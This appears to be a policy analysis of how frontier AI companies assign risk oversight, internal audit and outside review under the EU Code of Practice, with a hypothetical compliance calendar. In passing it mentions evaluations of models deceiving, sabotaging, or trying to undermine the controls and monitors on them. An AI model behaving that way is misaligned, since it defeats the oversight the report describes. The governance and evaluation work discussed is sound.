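Alphabet almost certainly has an internal audit department whose head reports to the board's audit committee. Nasdaq, where Alphabet and Anthropic trade, does not require companies to have an internal audit department, although the New York Stock Exchange does. But American law requires managers of listed companies to assess their financial controls every year, and companies of Alphabet's size normally use internal auditors for that work. The audit committee's members also sit on the Risk and Compliance Committee, so audit findings about Gemini would easily reach the people best placed to oversee systemic risk.

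There is no public evidence that Alphabet's auditors have examined how DeepMind assesses Gemini. The governance section of DeepMind's safety framework does not mention audits. Auditors who usually check accounts and payment systems would need technical help to judge whether a test for deception is any good. Alphabet could hire that help or borrow it from a part of Google that does not build Gemini.

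In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to regular internal reviews of how it implements the policy. The policy doesn't specify who conducts these reviews or who receives the results, and it names no head of audit. The compliance post Anthropic advertised includes testing the company's controls, but whoever holds it works for the compliance department and is closer to a monitor than an auditor.

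Anthropic's stock market listing will probably change this, at least for its accounts. A newly listed company does not have to assess its financial controls until its second annual report, and many use the time to build an internal audit department. The prospectus and the audit committee's charter are the best places to check whether Anthropic has a head of audit and to whom that person reports. If the board has a safety and risk committee, as Sharma reports, the head of audit should also report to that committee on frontier risk.

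OpenAI has promised to assess, at least every 12 months, whether its framework is adequate. If it finds that it has not followed the Code, it will draw up a plan to correct this. An assurer should answer a similar question, but the Code requires this assessment from every signatory in addition to the assurance role. OpenAI's legal function also helps decide what the assessment is based on.

The results may not reach OpenAI's overseers either. The published text requires OpenAI to show the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and the Irish board any material updates to the framework, but not the assessment itself. If a critical assessment led to no update, management could therefore be the only ones to see it. OpenAI may well have an internal auditor already, since it plans to go public, but its framework does not mention one.

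### Anthropic's outside reviewers

The Future of Life Institute compared safety frameworks with the Code in 2025 and found that the companies' audit provisions were mostly about security. Anthropic's policy provided for audits of its security programme, with the findings going to management. OpenAI's called for independent third-party security audits. Google DeepMind's framework mentioned auditing only as an example of a safeguard. The comparison is still roughly right about internal audit but out of date on external review, where Anthropic has changed the most.

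Anthropic's current policy provides for two kinds of outside review. In the first, which Anthropic had already committed to in 2025, a third party checks about once a year whether the company kept the policy's main procedural commitments. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could establish, for example, that a Risk Report reached the board late, but not that it underestimated a danger. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the result or to send it to the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

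The second kind, external review of the Risk Reports, covers substance. Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules for these reviewers are fairly strict. The ban on financial interests covers the reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and anyone above them in its hierarchy. The individuals also may not have family or romantic ties to anyone at Anthropic, or live with anyone who works there. Reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation.

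Anthropic gives the reviewers a nearly unredacted report and asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is, and they say where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. They also judge the redactions in the public version, including whether any conceal something relevant to a disagreement.

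However, Anthropic rarely has to arrange such a review. Unless the LTBT requests one, Anthropic must arrange it only if the report covers a model that Anthropic itself has concluded crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. Both conditions must hold. Before the LTBT could request reviews, GovAI warned that Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework". The LTBT's right to request them largely answers that criticism, provided the trustees use it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that they had not done so for the August 2026 report, and he thought they should at least request a review of the next one.

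Anthropic has nevertheless invited reviews from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose. METR began with a pilot, its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and published two more reviews in the first half of 2026.

The first of these, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), came out in March and concerned Claude Opus 4.6. METR worked from an unredacted copy and found that the report generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places. Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR reviewed both versions.

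METR was more critical in May. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. That conclusion comes from an updated review, which took into account the changes METR (2026) expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

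METR's verdict does not mean that the risk was high, since a poor argument can have a true conclusion. But overseers need this kind of finding, because without METR the directors would have had only the executives' view and any feedback from other staff. The finding would have been more useful before May, by which time the report was more than two months old.

One of Anthropic's two kinds of review covers whether the company followed its procedures, and the other covers whether its reasoning about particular models is sound. Neither reviewer is responsible for judging whether the procedures are good enough, for instance whether news of a serious incident reaches the directors quickly, or whether cyberattacks and manipulation get as much scrutiny as biological weapons. A head of audit could take on those questions and report to the board on all of them together.

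### Outside reviewers at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has used outside testers for years, mainly to evaluate models. For GPT-5, it arranged external tests of the model's ability to work autonomously, deceive, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. After the Hugging Face breach, it also asked METR to investigate an incident for which OpenAI was responsible. METR published a detailed report in late August.

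How much the overseers can learn from that report depends on what OpenAI let the investigators see. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted any information for the audit by METR and Redwood, and requested an answer by 24 September. A list of anything OpenAI withheld would be more useful to the AI Office than a general assurance that the company cooperated.

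In November OpenAI agreed to let four organisations work inside the company temporarily. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* come closest to the assurance role. For six weeks from early December, staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, so they will assess the company's tests as well as its models. The SSC will receive their complete, unredacted findings. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute to the SSC.

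No other outside reviewer at the three companies has such a clear public reporting line to a board committee. But Transluce's published terms do not mention OpenAI's Irish directors, so OpenAI would need to send the findings to those directors too.

The other three organisations have different tasks:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed during its largest reinforcement learning run to date.
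- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That is closer to support than to assurance.

Critics think OpenAI is delivering less than it promised. Sam Altman said in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers consider the pilot far more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, decides on their requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally.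 Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but sees it as a step back from Altman's pledge.

The limits on publication matter less for the Code than for the public, because an assurer reports mainly to the overseers, and the SSC will get the full text from Transluce. The limits on access are more serious because the committee cannot learn what Transluce was not allowed to see, though Transluce will at least report which requests OpenAI refused. The pilot is also short and focuses on alignment, so the SSC will not learn much from it about OpenAI's process for biological weapons.

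For Google, the only public outside review is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), which also covered Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested internal models and examined non-public evidence to assess whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. It also surveyed 349 technical staff and managers about how they use AI tools at work. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public version.

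The exercise lasted about a month and covered part of loss of control, one of the Code's four risks. It is not public whether any Alphabet director read Google's private report. If the Risk and Compliance Committee received it, Google could cite at least one case of independent evidence about frontier risk reaching its overseers.

Much of the public outside review at all three companies therefore depends on METR, a nonprofit with limited capacity that needs the companies' permission to continue. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that no well-established organisations exist for reviewing Risk Reports. GovAI suggested that Anthropic commit to working with organisations that review these reports, which would give others a reason to enter the field.

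### The October dismissals

Outside reviewers depend on employees to tell them where to look. In early October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all members of its safety staff. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI said the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not give details or link the dismissals to METR, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

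The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the investigation, and that he tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material, and board members knew of the work. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

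Wang's case is different. She says OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. On either side's version, her dismissal is weak evidence of whether staff can talk to outside reviewers.

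In Korbak's case, both accounts may be true. If he gave METR something without following the right procedure, OpenAI could call that mishandling sensitive information and he could call it doing his job. The disagreement is over whether there was a clear procedure. OpenAI could resolve it by showing the SSC the written rules that applied in August and the findings of its investigation.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who do not know what they may tell a reviewer will probably tell the reviewer very little. American law gives financial auditors some protection against this by forbidding a listed company's executives to mislead or coerce them. METR and Transluce have to rely on their agreements with OpenAI. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would be an easy way to repair some of the damage.

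The letter also raised the fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. That has not happened, since METR is one of the four organisations in the November pilot. But the pilot restricts how reviewers can use what staff tell them. Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The rule is defensible for a public report, because employees can be wrong, but an assurer should be free to pass unconfirmed information to the overseers in private.

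### Which company comes closest

| Point | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit function | Regular internal reviews of its safety policy; who conducts them is unclear | Yearly assessment of its framework, with the legal function closely involved | Almost certain at Alphabet |
| Named head of audit for systemic risk | None in its safety policy | None in its framework | None in its framework |
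| Reporting line to the overseers | Not specified for the internal and yearly reviews | Transluce reports to the SSC; no line to the Irish board in the published terms | Probably to Alphabet's audit committee |
| Frontier risk in the audit scope | Yes, in external reviews of Risk Reports | Partly, in temporary pilots | No public evidence |
| Outside reviews in 2026 | METR's reviews of two risk reports | METR's investigation of the breach; four pilots | METR's study of four companies |

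On the public evidence, Anthropic comes closest of the three companies. It has rules for choosing independent reviewers, a yearly check on its procedures, and a published review in which the reviewers rejected one of its arguments about catastrophic risk. But it could not claim the presumption on this basis, because no public document makes a particular person or body responsible for telling the overseers whether the whole process is adequate.

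Google may have the least left to do to fill the assurance role. It would have a better claim to that role than Anthropic or OpenAI if Alphabet's audit committee added DeepMind's risk process to the internal auditors' yearly plan and paid for technical help. Alphabet may already have done this, and the audit plan would show it. For Anthropic, the most useful missing documents are the yearly procedural review and a record of who received it. For OpenAI, the most useful are the first framework assessment and proof that the Irish directors saw it.

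## Changing the allocation and proving it to the AI Office

A board resolution is enough for most of the changes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may have to make. A change that a later board cannot simply reverse takes longer, because shareholders, trustees or, in OpenAI's case, two attorneys general may have to agree. The company must then be able to show the AI Office that the new arrangement works, and a well-drafted Framework alone does not prove that.

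### A board committee or an existing body

A risk committee of the board is the simplest remedy for weak oversight, because the presumption explicitly covers one. Under Delaware law, a board can normally create a committee by resolution, without a shareholder vote. Under Irish law, OpenAI's Irish board could also create one unless the company's constitution rules it out. Alphabet already has a suitable committee and would only have to amend the committee's charter. Anthropic would have to do the same if the safety and risk committee that its prospectus reportedly describes does not cover all four of the Code's risks.

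Finding three more directors who understand AI testing would probably be harder than paying them, because many people with the right experience work for a competitor or own shares in one. Amazon designs its share awards to be worth about $355,000 a year to each outside director, the median among comparable companies, according to its *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). At that rate, three more directors would cost about $1 million a year.

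One disadvantage of a committee is that the other directors may stop paying attention to the subject. Alphabet's board had a similar worry when it told shareholders that all its directors should be involved in AI. A charter can reduce the problem by requiring the committee to report to the full board after every meeting.

A company can give the role to a body it already has instead of forming a committee. For Anthropic that would be the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), and for OpenAI the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Both have advantages a new committee would lack, since the trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and the SSC can already halt a release. The body would need a written mandate covering all four risks and a few technical staff who report to it rather than to the executives. It should also have a right to hear about serious incidents and "near misses", which the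 Code defines as situations that could have become serious incidents but did not.

OpenAI may not need a new agreement to staff the SSC. OpenAI Group PBC (the PBC) has already promised the Foundation reasonable staff and services free of charge, and the SSC could ask for them.

The LTBT can replace directors who oversee risk badly, which is a good argument against making it Anthropic's overseer. If the trustees oversaw risk themselves, they would share the blame for any failure, and nobody could judge it independently. A committee of directors elected by the LTBT avoids this problem, and the trustees could keep their right to request external reviews.

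Whichever body a company chooses, it has to decide how permanent the new rights should be. A board can grant information rights and a budget through an internal policy, but it can withdraw them just as easily. A contract with the trustees or an amendment to the trust agreement would be harder to undo. Neither has to be difficult to put in place if the trustees and the board both want it.

### Connecting a subsidiary's board to its parent

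When the provider is a subsidiary but its parent's governance bodies actually oversee risk, the usual remedy is a delegation agreement. OpenAI would need one if it wanted the SSC to oversee risk on behalf of its Irish company. Google would need one if it wanted Alphabet's risk committee to act for whichever subsidiary provides Gemini. The boards of the parent and the subsidiary must both approve the agreement, but outside shareholders don't have to, so a group could put one in place within weeks.

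Such an agreement is hard to enforce, since a subsidiary is unlikely to sue the parent that chooses its directors. The agreement should therefore have consequences that do not require a court. For example, it could automatically postpone a European release unless the subsidiary's board has had the Model Report for at least three working days. The subsidiary's outside directors should also have their own lawyer review the draft agreement, because otherwise the group's legal department would act for both sides.

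A group could also make the parent the provider. This is a better solution in principle because it would put the legal duties and the power over research in the same company. But the parent would then need an authorised representative in the EU, the group might have to rewrite its contracts with European customers, and the facts would have to support the change. For OpenAI, it would solve only part of the problem, since the SSC belongs to the Foundation, which sits above both the PBC and OpenAI OpCo.

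### Separating the executive roles, or defending their combination

A company whose safety lead also runs research can appoint somebody else as its support executive. The chief executive can often do this alone, and the charter does not need to change. Giving the new executive real control over risk assessments is harder, because most of the people who conduct them work in research. Moving them to a new department could slow their work and cut them off from colleagues who know the models best. A compromise is to leave the testers where they are but let the support executive set the test plan, receive the raw results and sign the assessment.

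The appointment would mean more if the chief executive could not quietly reverse it. An AI company could add a sentence to its risk committee's charter that copies the EU's protection for banks' heads of risk.

The other option is to keep the roles together, give up the presumption and defend the arrangement under the basic duty. The Code's recital on innovation leaves some room for this. According to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a provider may be able to demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" through more efficient alternative means. Signatories agree that such innovations deserve recognition as advances in the state of the art. The drafters probably had technical methods in mind, but the wording does not exclude an unusual division of responsibilities.

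However, "demonstrate" sets a high standard. A company would need evidence such as releases that the combined officer had delayed, or outside reviews that had reached the same conclusions about risk. Anthropic's evidence of this kind is mixed, since METR's May 2026 review rejected one of the company's arguments.

Giving up the presumption is sensible for a few months, for instance while a company looks for a new executive. It is a poor permanent choice, because the company would have to defend its arrangement again whenever the people or the risks changed. Appointing someone takes more effort at first but avoids having to repeat that defence.

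### An audit line or an outside review

A company with an internal audit department can fill the assurance role by adding systemic risk to the audit plan and having the head of audit report on it to the overseers. The audit committee can usually arrange this by itself. Because internal auditors stay in the company, they can check the following year whether managers fixed the problems the audit found. But most internal auditors cannot tell a good capability test from a bad one.

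Outside reviewers can, but they leave when their contract ends and see only what the company allows. The two approaches work best together, with a head of audit who is responsible for the overall conclusion and hires specialists for the technical parts. The contract should require the specialists to send their full findings to the overseers, as Transluce's agreement with OpenAI does.

Cost is a weak reason for large companies to delay a thorough review of how they manage frontier risk. Amazon reported that Ernst & Young's audit of its 2025 accounts and financial controls cost about $47 million, and a frontier risk review would cost a small fraction of that. The shortage of qualified reviewers is a better reason for delay, but companies could ease it by offering longer contracts.

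### Who has to approve each change

The table shows which changes the directors can make themselves. The entries for the LTBT and the SSC depend partly on Anthropic's trust agreement and the contract between the Foundation and the PBC, neither of which was public as of the last report.

| Change | Is a board resolution enough? | What would need wider consent |
|---|---|---|
| Create a risk committee or extend its charter | Yes | At Alphabet, dissolving the present committee could breach the court-approved settlement that created it |
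| Make the LTBT the overseer | Probably, if the trustees accept | Permanent rights need a change to the trust agreement; new share rights need a change to the certificate of incorporation and a shareholder vote |
| Make the SSC an overseer for EU purposes | Probably, with the agreement of the Foundation, the PBC and the Irish board | Reducing the SSC's existing powers would need the attorneys general |
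| Sign a delegation agreement | Yes, from both boards | None |
| Make the parent the provider | Usually | A representative in the EU and possibly new customer contracts |
| Appoint a support executive | Yes, and the chief executive may not need one | None |
| Create an audit line or hire reviewers | Yes, or a decision of the audit committee | None |

OpenAI can probably add to the SSC's duties without the attorneys general's approval, because its agreement with California lists what the SSC must be able to do but does not limit it to those tasks. Informing both attorneys general first would still be sensible. The SSC might need more meetings and staff if it also had to answer the AI Office's questions, and the two states have an interest in whether it still has time for its original job.

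### How Microsoft and Amazon assign oversight

Microsoft and Amazon have signed the Code and have ordinary boards, with no trust or nonprofit above them. But their published frameworks are as vague about oversight as Google's.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its name with OpenAI's document, leaves the final decision on releasing a model to the executive officers responsible for AI governance or their delegates. They receive the test results and a recommendation, which must show that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The framework is subject to "independent internal audit and board oversight" but does not name a committee. It is still clearer on assurance than OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, which do not mention internal audit.

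Microsoft's board has a suitable committee, the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Its charter, which Microsoft quotes on its corporate responsibility website, includes oversight of policies and risks that concern responsible AI. That mandate is more explicit than the one Alphabet's risk committee has. All members of Microsoft's standing board committees are independent, according to the company's *Board Committees*. But the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee also deals with environmental sustainability, privacy, antitrust, trade and national security, so it can give only part of its time to frontier models.

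Below the board, Microsoft has a Responsible AI Council of corporate vice presidents, which holds quarterly oversight meetings. President Brad Smith and Chief Technology Officer Kevin Scott lead it. Like Google's councils, it is made up of executives, so it cannot take the directors' place. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) says that the company's responsible AI leaders regularly speak to the board committee "to enable visibility into progress". Visibility alone is not oversight, because a committee can hear about progress without questioning a decision.

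Amazon's published safety framework dates from February 2025, five months before the Code. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) still used it in January 2026 to evaluate Nova 2.0 Lite, one of Amazon's models. If a model exceeds one of the framework's danger thresholds, the testers report this to the senior vice president in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Amazon's senior leadership then approves the safeguards and decides whether to go ahead. Reporting to two people outside model development is a good feature, but the rule does not cover a model that falls just short of a threshold, and the framework gives the board no role.

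The proxy statement fills some of that gap. Amazon's Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee oversees risks related to "responsible AI development and AI governance". One member, Andrew Ng, was the founding lead of Google's Brain deep learning project, so the committee has technical knowledge that Alphabet's risk committee lacks. The committee met four times in 2025, and the statement lists eight matters it reviewed, including Amazon's approach to AI, directors' pay and public relations.

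Both companies could therefore come much closer to the presumption by naming these committees in their frameworks and requiring regular reports on systemic risk. They may already have done so in the versions they give the AI Office. The comparison also shows that unusual governance is not the main cause of the problem. The Future of Life Institute (2025) also found no oversight body in xAI's August 2025 framework. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers that the Code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practices, and the published frameworks support this view on board oversight.

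### What the company has to write down

The first document is the Framework, which Measure 1.1 requires to describe how the company allocates responsibility for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The measure allows a "high-level description" of the risk processes but does not use that qualifier for the allocation. This wording is a good reason to expect the Framework to name bodies and posts. A general statement that every level of the company has clear duties, such as Google DeepMind's, would not be enough.

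It is better for the Framework to name posts than people, because people leave. It should then state who takes over when a post is empty and what happens if an overseeing body loses members. Both situations have already arisen, in OpenAI's Preparedness team and on Anthropic's board.

Any change to the allocation is a change to the Framework. Under Measure 1.3, the company must record how and why it made the update, with a version number and a date. Under Measure 1.4, it must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the updated Framework within five business days of confirming the update. The AI Office can therefore see when a company first named its overseer, and a company that did so the week after receiving a request for information would likely face questions about the timing.

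METR (2025) has published a template that combines the requirements of the Code and the Californian law, with sections on decision-making and record keeping. A company can use it as a starting point but still has to decide who does what.

The second set of documents stays inside the company until the AI Office asks for it. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk management. They must also record why they relied on a particular best practice or a more innovative approach. A company that gives up the presumption should justify its alternative in these records when it makes the choice.

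The measure lets companies keep these records in different places and compile them on request, but the records must already exist. Minutes written a year later to answer a question from the AI Office are worth little as evidence. It is also unclear how long companies must keep records of decisions, because the ten-year minimum comes directly after a list of technical documents about the model, and the text introduces the records of decisions only afterwards. Keeping everything for ten years is the safe choice and costs very little.

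The third document is the public summary. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish shortened versions of their Framework and Model Reports, but only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They can remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A company would have little reason to withhold the name of the committee that oversees risk, since it helps neither attackers nor competitors, but it could still argue that the public does not need to know it.

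The AI Office can also compare the confidential Framework with public statements. If Alphabet's Framework described the risk committee as the standing overseer of Gemini, the AI Office might ask why the board told shareholders in April 2026 that the committee helps with AI risks "as needed". Alphabet could best explain the difference with a dated resolution adopted after that statement.

### When the papers are in order and the oversight is not

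A company can complete the mapping on paper, by naming a risk committee, a support executive and a head of audit in its Framework and giving each a suitable written mandate, and still not adhere to the Code. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also states that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

A committee that hardly ever meets is the easiest failure to detect. Minutes and attendance lists would reveal it, as would agendas that put systemic risk last, after an hour on other subjects. But the number of meetings is a crude measure. A committee that meets four times a year can oversee a process reasonably well if it also receives news between meetings. Monthly meetings add little if the committee hears the same presentation each time.

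A committee without staff is harder to recognise, because its papers may look excellent. The AI Office should ask who wrote them. If the executives under review prepare every paper and answer every question, the committee is relying on a single source. Comparing the committee's budget with its actual spending would also help, because a committee that never uses its right to hire advisers may not know what to ask them.

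Timing is the most revealing evidence. For any important decision, a company should be able to give the dates on which the evidence was ready, the executives decided and the overseers heard. If the overseers always hear after the executives have decided, they are being informed of decisions rather than overseeing them. This need not breach the Code, which lets executives decide first. But the overseers can then influence only later decisions, so the company should have examples of when they did.

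An investigator could also trace how news of one incident moved up the company. At OpenAI, they would start with the staff's advice of 27 June 2026 to let the test continue, then find out when the head of the testing team knew, when anyone outside that team knew, and from which paper the SSC first learned of it. This would show more about the reporting line than any organisation chart. A good general test is whether the overseers hear about a serious incident before the AI Office does.

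Decisions that overseers changed are strong evidence that the overseers matter. The best public example is Zico Kolter's testimony that the SSC twice requested a delay. A lack of such decisions is harder to interpret, because executives who expect tough questions may withdraw a weak proposal before the committee sees it. A committee that has never rejected a proposal may therefore still be effective. In that case, the questions it asked and whether it got answers are better evidence of its effectiveness.

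Staff can reveal what the minutes leave out, since company lawyers often keep minutes short because outsiders may read them. Measure 8.3 lists other signs of a healthy risk culture, including anonymous surveys in which employees say they know how to raise a concern and feel comfortable doing so, reporting channels that people actually use, and a ban on retaliation against staff who inform the authorities.

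Companies tend to publish figures about activity, which are easier to collect. Microsoft reports that 99% of its employees completed its latest business conduct training, in which responsible AI is a prominent topic, and that it supported more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses of AI between July 2025 and June 2026. These figures show that the programme is large, but to judge whether it affects teams' decisions, the AI Office would need to know how many reviews led a team to change or abandon its plans.

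### A calendar for a first model

Deadlines put pressure on oversight. Suppose Larkfield, an American developer, is about to release its first model with systemic risk. Its Irish subsidiary is the provider, and the two companies have a delegation agreement. Larkfield notifies the Commission on 1 September and plans to release the model on 12 October.

Measure 1.1 requires Larkfield to confirm the Framework no later than four weeks after the notice (29 September) and no later than two weeks before the release (28 September), so the earlier date applies. Larkfield cannot gain time by delaying the notice, because the Act requires notice within two weeks after the model meets the computation threshold or the company learns that it will.

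Under Larkfield's own rules, the parent's risk committee and the Irish board must both approve the Framework before it counts as confirmed, so both approvals are needed by 28 September. The following schedule leaves a few days to spare.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August | The parent's board adopts the committee's charter, and both boards approve the delegation agreement. Larkfield appoints a support executive and a head of audit. |
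| 1 September | Larkfield notifies the Commission. The head of audit receives the draft Framework. |
| 14 September | The head of audit sends both bodies a report on whether the planned processes are adequate. |
| 17 September | The risk committee meets, questions the executives and asks for changes. |
| 22 September | The Irish board meets and receives the committee's written answers to its questions. |
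| 24 September | Both bodies approve the final text, which confirms the Framework. |
| **28 September** | **Last possible day for confirmation.** |
| 1 October | Last day to give the AI Office the Framework, five business days after 24 September. |
| 6 October | The risk committee examines the Model Report and the reasons for going ahead. |
| 8 October | The Irish board examines the same documents and can delay the European release. |
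| 12 October | Larkfield releases the model and gives the AI Office the Model Report. |

In September, the head of audit can judge only the Framework's design, because nobody has used it yet. Tests of whether people follow it should come in the next few months, in time for the first yearly assessment, due by 12 October of the following year.

The Code lets Larkfield send the AI Office an interim Model Report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late, if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Larkfield should not make its own overseers wait for the full report too, because they would then see it about three weeks after the release.

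If the risk committee met only quarterly, in mid-August and mid-November, it would have no final draft to approve in August, and both deadlines would have passed by November. Postponing the release to December would also move the two-week deadline, but the four-week deadline runs from the notice and would stay at 29 September, so Larkfield would gain only one day.

Larkfield could change its rules so that the executives alone confirm the Framework. That would meet the deadline without breaching the Code, but the committee would first see the Framework a month after the model's release. Alternatively, the committee could approve the text in writing without a meeting. Delaware law allows this if every member agrees, and Amazon's board uses both written consents and special meetings when it needs to act between its regular ones. But a written consent doesn't show that the members discussed the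 Framework, and the AI Office will want evidence of that discussion for a company's first Framework.

A special meeting is therefore the best solution, and a two-hour video call would be enough. Before it notifies the Commission, Larkfield should add a rule to the committee's charter requiring a special meeting within three weeks of every such notice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have less need to hurry, because they already have Frameworks and the Code sets no fixed date for updating one to change who oversees risk. They will still need such a rule if their committees are to examine a new model before its release, since the next quarterly meeting may also come too late for that.
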